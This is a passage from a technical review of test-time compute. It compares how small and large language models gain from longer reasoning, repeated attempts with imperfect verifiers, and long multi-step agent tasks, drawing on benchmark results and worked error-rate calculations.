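The 30B model improved far more, from 0.058 to 0.310, and then leveled off. But it is a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, the fewest of the five. At the lowest limit it scored below all the others and no better than it did without reasoning. Much of its later gain therefore probably came from lifting a limit that was too low for it. Tuck and Verma suggest that it needs more reasoning steps to compensate for doing less computation per token. Their experiment supports the view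 that large models gain more from extra reasoning only if size is measured by stored parameters, since the model with the fewest active parameters gained the most.

The puzzles also show a limit on what reasoning can do. Turning it on helped every model, but mostly by removing wrong words. For the 4B model, the share of its words that were correct rose by 0.454, while the share of valid words it found rose by only 0.080. No model used a forbidden letter in any final answer, so checking the letters was not the main problem. The models failed to think of valid words, including common ones such as "data" and "papa", and more checking does little to fix that.

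Two closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, did much better, reaching 0.680 and 0.761, and both were still improving at the highest budget. Their developers sell them as small, cheap models but have not published their sizes. GPT-5-mini scored 0.418 above the best Qwen3 result, while the best results of the 4B and 32B Qwen3 models were 0.156 apart. Scores differed more between model families than between sizes within the Qwen3 family.

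*LONGREASONARENA* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also found gains for a strong model and none for a small one. Models were given a programming problem and an input, and had to work out the result by following an algorithm step by step. The three difficulty levels require roughly 1,000, 100,000 and a million tokens of reasoning. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its accuracy by 2.4, 1.5 and 5.8 points on the three levels, bringing it to 33.6% on the hardest. Extending Qwen3-8B's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens changed its accuracy by no more than 0.3 points at any level.

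A higher effort setting makes the model reason for longer, and OpenAI trained its models to use that setting, whereas a larger context window only raises the maximum length. If Qwen3-8B was already stopping on its own before 32,000 tokens, the extra room went unused. If it wrote more, it was working at lengths beyond those in its original training, because the larger window relies on a technique that stretches the range of positions the model can track. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model lacked the ability to sustain long reasoning. They may be right, but their experiment can't distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of training at such lengths. Neither setting had room for the million tokens that the hardest problems nominally need.

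At a single setting on the same benchmark, the larger model scores higher, as usual. Qwen3-4B scored 47.3%, 13.0% and 8.3% on the three levels, and Qwen3-32B scored 56.3%, 20.3% and 13.5%. As the tasks get longer, both scores fall, so the gap shrinks from 9.0 to 5.2 points, but the ratio of the larger model's score to the smaller's grows from 1.2 to 1.6.

### A smaller model with the higher curve

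Inkling-Small, a Thinking Machines Lab model with 12 billion active parameters, outscored the lab's larger Inkling, with 41 billion, on Humanity's Last Exam at every effort level. This doesn't show that extra reasoning helps smaller models catch up, because Inkling-Small was already ahead at minimal effort. The most likely cause is its later and better training, which used Inkling itself as a teacher, so the pair is poor evidence about the effect of size. The results do show that a developer can put a smaller model ahead of its larger relative on a very hard test, and that higher effort settings do not necessarily put the larger model back in the lead.

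Inkling-Small also did slightly better than Inkling with about a quarter of the computation on GDPval-AA, which rates models on professional work. It scored 1269 using 23,000 tokens per task, and Inkling scored 1238 using 28,600. The computation estimate assumes two operations per active parameter per token.

Inkling keeps its lead in factual knowledge and on the τ³-Banking agent test, where Inkling-Small wrote 5,100 tokens per task and Inkling wrote 8,400. With the same computation as Inkling, Inkling-Small could have written more than five times as many tokens. These results don't show whether that would have helped, because even at its highest effort setting it stopped far short of that length.

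### Training sets the slope

Two models of the same size can respond very differently to a larger token budget. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Budget Internalization* by giving small reasoning models further training under short token limits. Such limits are common in reinforcement learning because long attempts take a lot of compute. An attempt that reaches the limit without a final answer earns no reward, even if the reasoning was going well.

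Researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and tested it on 60 AIME problems. The trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original with a 4,000-token limit, but 30.2 points lower with a 64,000-token limit. The original kept improving as the limit rose and used an average of 27,300 tokens at the largest limit, while the trained model used about 5,000 and had stopped improving.

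The next table gives results from a related set of experiments, with one run for each kind of training. The first trained model learned from difficult mathematics problems under an 8,000-token limit, and the second from easier problems under the same limit. The last two learned from examples of correct answers. One set of examples was naturally short. For the other, the researchers cut the reasoning off at about 4,000 tokens and made the model answer.

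| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Difficult problems, 8,000-token limit | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Easier problems, 8,000-token limit | 2.8% | 20.7% | 52.7% | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| Naturally short examples | 0.3% | 7.8% | 30.3% | 63.5% | 83.0% |
| Cut-off examples | 7.1% | 18.5% | 26.1% | 37.7% | 40.4% |

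The cutting-off itself seems to cause the loss at large budgets. Training on cut-off answers lowered the model's score by 38 points at 64,000 tokens, while training on short answers that had ended naturally did no harm at large budgets. Training on easier problems, where attempts seldom hit the limit, also did much less damage than training on hard ones. Zavidnyi and colleagues also tried giving the model a short extra allowance to answer whenever an attempt reached the limit. That almost removed the loss at large budgets, but it also removed the gain at small ones. None of their methods kept the gain at small budgets without a loss at large ones.

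Part of the gain at small token budgets came from learning to finish answers within the limit. The original model ran out of tokens on every AIME problem at the 4,000-token limit, so its score of 0.3% is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Luv Verma documents the same problem in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). With 256 tokens per answer, Qwen3-8B solved 51.6% of grade-school problems when it answered directly but only 8.4% with reasoning turned on, because it used up all its tokens before giving an answer.

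A user can't easily undo the effect by demanding more reasoning. The researchers removed the trained model's final answer, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. On AIME with the 64,000-token limit, this added about 2,600 tokens but didn't improve accuracy. The trained model lost less accuracy on science and coding questions. The version trained with an 8,000-token limit scored 2.2 points lower than the original model on GPQA-Diamond and used less than half as many tokens, which many users would consider a good trade.

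The version of the 4B model trained on difficult problems stops improving at 16,000 tokens, with a score of 56.5%, while the original gains another 45 points beyond that budget. Flat curves for small models may therefore reflect how developers trained them rather than their size, and testing only one version could mislead a comparison between sizes. But all the models in the experiment were small, so it remains unknown whether large models lose as much from the same training.

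In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, size also did not predict which models benefited from longer reasoning. Qwen3-32B did much better on hard problems when it reasoned for longer, but three other models with 32 billion parameters gained at most one point, and the far larger DeepSeek-R1 did worse.

The two groups disagree about the cause. Agarwal and colleagues blame a bias toward short answers in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, which gives short correct answers extra weight. Zavidnyi and colleagues removed that division and still saw a loss of 23.1 points at 64,000 tokens, compared with 22.3 when they kept it, so in their experiment, at least, the token limit caused the loss.

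The smaller Qwen models' large gains from reasoning partly depend on distillation from larger models. The Qwen Team took an 8B model that scored 42.8% on AIME 2025 and continued its training in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 55.5%. Distillation, in which the model learned from a larger model's judgments of its answers, raised it to 65.5% with about a tenth of the computing time. The Qwen Team used distillation for all of its models up to 14B and for the 30B model.

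### When longer reasoning hurts

Some models get worse if they reason for too long. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested two older 32B models on AIME problems with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the reasoning off at the budget and adding "Wait" if a model tried to finish early. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model rose from 28.2% to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then slipped to 54.9%. The other model, s1-32B, peaked at 47.6% and fell to 45.8%.

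In about two-thirds of 80 reviewed cases where a right answer had turned into a wrong one, the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the right answer. In one case, it correctly counted 220 possibilities, then decided it might have counted some twice and changed its answer to 198.

The evidence for an overall decline on AIME is weak. With 60 problems, a drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues also count 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, which would imply a collapse in accuracy that their scores do not show. The leveling-off is more credible, but it too was measured on reasoning that the researchers prolonged artificially. A model that ends its own reasoning may stop before further reasoning reduces its accuracy.

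A few results suggest that small models are more prone to this problem. When OpenAI raised gpt-oss-20b from medium to high reasoning effort, its score fell from 42.6% to 38.0% on a test of airline customer service and from 12.9% to 10.8% on the hard part of HealthBench. The 120B model improved on both. But the 20B model also improved on most of OpenAI's other tests.

The best reasoning length also depends on a problem's difficulty. On MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and about 7,500 on the hardest. Problems that are hard for a small model may be easy for a large one, so the small model may need a larger budget for the same question. A test that gives both models the same fixed number of tokens can therefore cut the small model short or push the large one past the length at which it is most accurate. Comparing each model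 at its own best budget avoids this, provided the token limits are high enough to reach it. The experiments on reasoning length cited here stop at 64,000 tokens, while agents can use millions.

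## Whether a small model can find its own right answers

Besides reasoning for longer, a small model can make many attempts at the same task, but then something has to pick a correct one. A benchmark that counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds skips this step.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured the two steps separately. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a version of that model further trained on command-line work called Tmax-9B, and the open-weight frontier model GLM-5.2. Each model made 32 attempts at each of 100 command-line tasks in the TBLite benchmark. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of single attempts and Tmax-9B in 55.1%. When the benchmark's own grader picked a successful attempt whenever there was one among the 32, the scores rose to 92.0% and 84.0%, and the gap shrank from 17.7 points to 8.0.

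Suvarna and colleagues then removed the grader. Each model read the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and chose the one it rated most likely to have succeeded. They repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 harder tasks.

| What picks among Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
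| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| The benchmark's grader | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| *For comparison: one attempt by GLM-5.2* | 72.8% | 62.3% |

On TBLite, when Qwen3.5-9B chose among its own attempts, it recovered only 28% of the gap between choosing at random and choosing with the grader. After 32 attempts and 32 checks, it still scored 19 points below a single attempt by GLM-5.2. On one task, only one of its 32 attempts succeeded, but it rated 31 as successes, so its choice was no better than chance. GLM-5.2 found the successful attempt every time.

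Having GLM-5.2 choose among the small model's attempts helped, but the result was still worse than giving GLM-5.2 the task itself. Using a frontier model as a judge therefore makes sense only if judging costs much less than having it attempt the task. The judges in this experiment could read transcripts but not run anything, so a small model that can write and run its own tests might choose better.

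### Kinds of verifier

Majority voting works for numbers and for the colored grids of the ARC puzzles, but not for programs, because two working programs are rarely identical. It is also weakest when few of the answers are right, which is when a small model most needs many attempts.

A reward model is a language model trained to produce scores. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines an outcome reward model as one that gives a single score to a complete solution, and a process reward model as one that scores each step. Step scores can guide a search while the generator, the model that writes the answers, is still working. But process reward models trained on mathematics tend to fail in other subjects, according to *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026). Generative verifiers, which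 write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, transfer more reliably.

Any general language model can act as a generative verifier if a user asks it whether an answer is right. In self-checking, the model that wrote the answer also judges it. This needs no second model, but the misconceptions that produced a wrong answer may also lead the model to accept it.

Exact checkers are ordinary programs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are exact for those inputs, but a program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs.

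### When a verifier accepts some wrong answers

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. If a model is right with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that an accepted answer is right is:

*p* / (*p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*))

For a small model that is right 2% of the time, the chance that an accepted answer is right is 0.02 / 0.069, or about 29%. For a large model that is right 30% of the time, it is 0.30 / 0.335, or about 90%. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they do not change either chance. The table uses the general formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026).

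| Attempts allowed | Large model | Small model | Gap in points | Gap with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 2.0% | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 88.0% | 14.8% | 73.2 | 78.9 |
| 100 | 89.6% | 29.0% | 60.6 | 13.3 |
| No limit | 89.6% | 29.0% | 60.6 | 0.0 |

The small model can solve every task, so it would eventually catch up with the large model if it had a perfect verifier. With this imperfect verifier, the budget multiplier is infinite because no number of attempts brings the small model up to the 30% success rate of a single unchecked attempt by the large model.

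The verifier is 20 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so it multiplies both models' odds of being right by 20. The small model's odds go from 1:49 to 20:49, and the large model's go from 3:7 to 60:7. For the small model's accepted answers to match the large model's 90% reliability, a verifier would have to accept only 0.24% of the wrong ones.

Real verifiers can have error rates well above 5%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, 5% of the small model's accepted answers would be right, compared with 52% of the large model's. The review also cites a stricter reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. With this verifier, the figures would rise to 38% and 93%. A small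 model with a large budget is better off with the strict verifier, because it can make up for wrongly rejected answers by making more attempts.

Running the same check twice helps only if the second run can catch mistakes that the first missed. If the two verdicts were independent, only 0.25% of wrong answers would pass both checks, and 89% of the small model's accepted answers would be right. But *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models false acceptance as a property of each particular mistake. If the 5% of wrong answers that pass one check are all mistakes the verifier never catches, a second check changes nothing.

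### Programs that pass weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this kind of ceiling in code. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks that each have a small original set of tests and a much larger set that other researchers added later. They used the original tests as the verifier and the larger set to decide which programs were really correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

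Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, even the passing programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts could have closed the gap. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

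Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. That may be true, but the worked example produces the same pattern without assuming it. Even when a verifier is equally strict with both models, a larger share of the answers it accepts from the weaker model is wrong, because that model writes more wrong answers. There is evidence that weaker models' mistakes are individually easier to catch. If so, that advantage was too small here to make up for the greater number of mistakes.

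For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues estimated that the original tests accept about 25% of wrong programs. They also estimated that the model writes a correct program 87% of the time on the easier 58% of tasks and 13% of the time on the rest. At those rates, unlimited attempts would raise its success rate from 56% to only 72%.

More attempts can also do harm if a wrong program is worse than none. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in that experiment. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

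These were 2024 models writing single functions, and tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. Better tests would therefore raise the ceiling, but someone has to write them. Small models have made little progress without better tests. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (2026) tried 26 ways for small code models to select, check or repair their programs. None beat taking the first program that passes the available tests when given the same computation.

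### A 1B model against a 405B model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell and others, 2024) compared a model using extra inference with one about 14 times larger, and found that the extra inference was the better use of computation mainly on easier questions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, February 2025) reported a much more dramatic result from running Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with seven process reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion.

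Each small model's reported result is the best from three methods. One scored complete answers, another ran a single beam search, and the third ran several separate beam searches. Budgets usually ranged from 4 to 256 candidates. The large models in the comparison gave one answer per question.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 candidates | 72.2% | 10.0% |
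| Llama 3.2 3B | search | 75.6% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | one answer | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | search | 76.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | one answer | 74.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | search | 95.2% | 83.3% |
| o1 | one answer | 94.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one answer | 97.3% | 79.8% |

The 1B model in the paper's title wins by four questions out of 500 on MATH-500 and loses clearly on AIME. The 3B model wins on both tests, but by only two questions out of 30 on AIME. The 7B model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and already scored 92.4% on MATH-500 and 63.3% on AIME without any search.

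Liu and colleagues also applied their method to larger models on MATH-500, which is a fairer comparison. Qwen2.5 0.5B rose from 31.6% to 76.4% and Qwen2.5 72B from 83.8% to 91.8%, so the gap shrank from 52 points to 15. The small model failed 4.2 times as often as the large one before and 2.9 times as often after, so the gap didn't shrink only because scores approached 100%.

Much of that gain came from the verifier. Majority voting alone raised the 0.5B model to 47.2%, so about two-thirds of its improvement depended on the reward model. For Qwen2.5 7B, Liu and colleagues published results with verifiers of two sizes:

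| Qwen2.5 7B with | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.8% | 13.3% |
| Majority voting | 83.6% | not given |
| A 7B verifier | 88.0% | 33.3% |
| A 72B verifier | 91.0% | 36.7% |

A verifier the same size as the generator provided most of the gain. But the 7B model's best result came with the 72B verifier, which suggests that the 0.5B model's 76.4% did as well. If so, a model 144 times larger judged the 0.5B model's work, possibly at every step, and it would be misleading to call the whole system a 0.5B model.

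The verifier also adds compute. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) counts two operations per parameter per token for verifiers too, so a 72B verifier that processes everything a 3B model generates does 24 times as much arithmetic as the 3B model. Liu and colleagues put inference at 3.07 × 10^17 operations for the 3B model and 4.25 × 10^17 for the 405B model, but do not say whether the first figure includes the verifier. If it doesn't, a 72B verifier would bring the total to about 7.7 × 10^18, or 18 times as much as the 405B model used. Even a 7B verifier would bring it to 2.4 times as much.

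The small system may therefore save no computation, but it needs far less memory. A 3B generator and a 7B verifier have 10 billion parameters in total, so someone with plenty of time could run both on a single consumer graphics card, which can't hold a 405B model.

Verifiers can also use much less computation than these. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), scoring 32 solutions took only 2.0% of the computation needed to write them, and combining the scores with voting raised accuracy by up to 5.1% over voting alone. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* also tests verifiers with only 19 million parameters.

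More seriously, a reward model may not work well with a generator other than the one that supplied its training data. With three of the seven verifiers, search by Llama 3.1 8B did worse than simple voting. When asked for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2, the model answered 660, and the verifier guiding the search scored this wrong answer 0.81 out of 1. With another verifier, the search found the right answer, 2220.

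### Small models as their own judges

Self-checking would avoid the need for a second model, but it can help only if a model is better at recognizing right answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for the improvement a model gets from filtering its own answers. Some later papers use the term for almost the opposite, the right answers that a verifier fails to find. Song, Zhang and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models not yet trained to follow instructions.

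On mathematics, the smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers under most methods. With the more reliable methods, larger models removed a larger share of their errors, and this share rose steadily with training compute. When Song and colleagues had one model check another's answers, the gain was larger with a stronger verifier and smaller with a stronger generator, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to notice.

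The difference was sharpest on Sudoku. Checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in, yet Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% of 4 × 4 puzzles and gained nothing from checking its answers. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% and gained another 17 points from checking. On trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point. A model that doesn't know a fact has little basis for judging an answer about it.

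In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. The newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models gained very little from a separate self-check, at any size. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check themselves as they reason. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

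Checking worked best when the verifier came from a different model family, and stronger models were better at verifying other families' answers. A second small model from another developer is therefore probably a better judge of a small model's answers than the model itself.

Asking a small model to criticize and rewrite its own answers does not seem to be a good use of tokens either. *Sample More, Reflect Less*, a 2026 comparison, tested seven prompting methods of this general kind on small models. With the same number of tokens, none beat voting among repeated attempts, and they did significantly worse in six of the 28 comparisons. Each comparison used 150 questions, so gains of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

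The command-line results are more encouraging. Choosing among its own attempts raised Qwen3.5-9B's TBLite score by 12 points. A transcript of command-line work contains error messages and test output, which give a judge evidence that a short written answer lacks. But GLM-5.2 used the same evidence better, so the gap between the models remained.

### Better verifiers from small models

Several weak verifiers can do better together than any one alone. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines the verdicts of up to 33 reward models and language-model judges. Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy largely from how often the verifiers agree, and gives the more accurate ones more weight. It needs known answers for only about 1% of the data.

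With 100 attempts per question, Weaver raised Llama 3.3 70B's average on four tests from 68.4% to 87.7%, slightly above the 86.7% that OpenAI's o3-mini scored with one attempt per question. With a perfect verifier, the average would have been 91.9%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, using only verifiers of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

| Test | 8B: voting, then Weaver | 70B: voting, then Weaver | Gap in points |
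|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 69.0%, 80.0% | 83.0%, 93.4% | 14.0, 13.4 |
| MMLU College | 72.7%, 85.7% | 84.1%, 94.9% | 11.4, 9.2 |
| MMLU Pro | 56.4%, 67.2% | 74.4%, 90.2% | 18.0, 23.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30.5%, 47.1% | 44.9%, 72.2% | 14.4, 25.1 |

The 8B system improved a great deal, but it fell further behind the larger model on the two harder tests, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU Pro, which covers a broad range of academic subjects. The larger model had larger verifiers, so the comparison shows what each system could do with verifiers near its own size. Someone limited to small models would also be limited to small verifiers.

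Running dozens of verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400-million-parameter verifier to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance. They report that this cut verification computation by 97.3% in one place in the paper and by 99.97% in another. They trained the small verifier on 80% of each benchmark and tested it on the rest, so it may do less well on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

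Training can also improve a small verifier directly. *AgentV-RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach small models to verify mathematics with tools. When the trained Qwen3-4B chose among 128 candidate answers on MATH-500, accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary Qwen3-4B and 51.8% for a 24B model without this training. Increasing the number of candidates from 32 to 128 raised accuracy by 5.2 points with the trained verifier but lowered it by 2.0 points with an untrained Qwen2.5 7B.

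These results suggest that small verifiers are weak partly because they lack training, which also limited how much small models could benefit from longer reasoning. But frontier developers can train verifiers too, and a better verifier helps both small and frontier models. According to the odds calculation, the small model catches up only if false acceptances become extremely rare.

### Tasks with cheap exact checkers

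Formal mathematics comes closest to that condition. A proof checker runs on an ordinary computer and rejects invalid proofs, so a small model can keep trying for as long as its owner likes. Brown and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B outperformed Llama 3 70B at equal computation on some tasks, including formal proofs. But the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement expresses what the user meant, and most mathematics is not written in a form it can process.

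Puzzles and planning problems with explicit rules are similar. Qwen-2 7B could not check a Sudoku grid by reasoning about it, but a few lines of code can do so perfectly. The disadvantage disappears if the small model can write that code or a user writes it once. In some tasks, the result itself shows whether an attempt succeeded. For example, an attempt to break into a computer either gains access or doesn't.

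Correct answers are harder to identify in ordinary software work than on coding benchmarks. Existing tests can show that a change broke something, but a new feature or newly reported bug usually has no test until someone writes one. When Brown and colleagues sampled 250 attempts per bug on SWE-bench Lite, they used the benchmark's tests to identify the successful fixes. A programmer with a new bug would have to find a working fix among the 250 candidates without such tests.

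Mathematics questions with numerical answers have no exact checker outside a benchmark, but voting works on them and developers have trained good reward models for them. Factual questions, advanced science, advice and most writing are hard to check, because judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. On these tasks, the model that is already right more often gains more from extra attempts.

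Even a perfect checker can only choose from the attempts the model has produced. In the main software experiment in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), which used SWE-bench, most of the remaining failures were tasks on which the model had produced no correct attempt.

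## Whether small models can use a large budget on long tasks

A small model may be able to do each step of a long task and still never complete the whole task correctly, because one mistake can spoil the result. Long tasks also use the largest budgets, with agents working through tens of millions of tokens. Small models will get less out of these budgets than frontier models if they make more mistakes per step, repair fewer of them or stop sooner.

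### How small error rates add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with a simple calculation. They assume that each step succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, and that the model can't repair an error. The chance of completing *t* steps is then *p*^*t*, and the longest task that the model completes with success rate *s* is:

*t* = ln *s* / ln *p*

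A model that is 99% reliable per step therefore completes a 69-step task about half the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes a task of about 693 steps at the same rate. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point.

The table also gives the budget multiplier for a user who has a perfect verifier for the finished task and starts over after each failure.

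| Steps in the task | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% reliable per step | Gap in points | Budget multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 53.9 | 5.2 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 74.1% | 69.2 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 36.8 | 10,600 |

The gap between the two models' success rates, in percentage points, is widest at about 250 steps and then shrinks because the stronger model starts to fail as well. But the number of attempts the weaker model needs to match one attempt by the stronger model keeps growing. At a thousand steps it is about 10,600, which no plausible difference in price would offset.

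### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The result changes if models can notice and repair errors. If a model repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do harm, harmful errors occur at a rate of (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) per step. The length of task the model can complete half the time, measured in steps, is then about 0.69 divided by that rate.

If the weaker model repairs 90% of its errors, it completes about 693 steps, as many as the stronger model does without any repairs. These repairs add little computation, since only about one step in a hundred needs redoing. But if the stronger model also repairs 90% of its errors, it completes about 6,900 steps, again ten times as many as the weaker model. If the weaker model repairs half of its errors and the stronger model repairs 99%, the weaker model completes about 138 steps and the stronger model about 69,000, or 500 times as many.

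Repair therefore narrows the gap only if the weaker model fixes a larger share of its errors than the stronger one does. Self-checking experiments by Song and colleagues suggest that it doesn't, since larger models removed a larger share of their own errors.

External checks help the weaker model much more than the stronger one. If a test suite or proof checker immediately rejects every wrong step, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time can retry its errors and needs an average of 1.01 tries per step, so a thousand-step task takes only 1% more work than a run without errors. If the checker can judge only the finished task, the same model needs about 23,000 complete attempts on average. The effect of task length therefore depends heavily on whether steps can be checked along the way.

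Retrying a step works only if the model can undo the failed attempt. For example, an agent can't take back an email it has sent. The model also needs some chance of success at every step, because no budget will get it past a step it can't do.

### Errors in a long run of simple steps

Sinha and colleagues tested how models carry out a plan by giving them a simple one. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without reasoning tokens.

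All but the two 4B models were almost perfect on the first turn. In both families, larger models kept the total right for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model that was right about 95% of the time on every turn would fall that far, and Qwen3-32B was clearly more accurate than that on its first turn.

Models became less reliable as the task went on, partly because earlier errors led to new ones. When the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, models made more mistakes at turn 100 as that share rose. Larger models handled long records better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but even they made more mistakes when the record contained many errors.

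When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, they were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained the models to pursue the right answer rather than continue a pattern. The models also no longer saw their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have approached each turn afresh. Larger models still lasted longer when all of them reasoned, so reasoning removed one cause of the gap between small and large models but left others.

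Other uses of the same number of tokens helped less than step-by-step reasoning. Voting among several answers from Gemma3 12B, with as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning, raised accuracy only slightly and left it below that of a larger model that answered directly. Rechecking the total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better, but it suits only tasks that don't depend on older information.

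The differences between frontier models were also large. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Gemini one in 540, a difference that short tests can't detect. The developers have not published these models' sizes, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of size.

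A small model that can write and run code could also add up the numbers with a short program, so it would not need to be reliable over 2,000 steps. The experiment matters more for tasks that a short program can't do. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs from three more realistic agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled errors leading to more errors. They acknowledge that it is hard to say objectively which steps in such runs are correct.

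### What tens of millions of tokens add

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, studied much larger budgets for AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Each reran part of its private test set on frontier models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. Both used a tool that condenses a run's history to fit in the context window.

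In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks were unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved when the budget rose to 50 million. Newer models were still improving at the highest budgets, while older models gained less. At AISI's budget limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The average cost per success fell and then rose as budgets grew, because beyond some point the extra turns mostly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong.

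This study compares older models with newer ones, not small models with large ones. Newer frontier models have had more training on long agent tasks, and small models can receive such training too. The results therefore show that the ability to use a large budget varies between models and improves over time, but not that it requires a large model. Ruiloba Portilla addresses the question more directly by grouping models by training compute. Models trained with more compute gained more per token on harder, longer tasks, and those trained with less gained more on easier ones.

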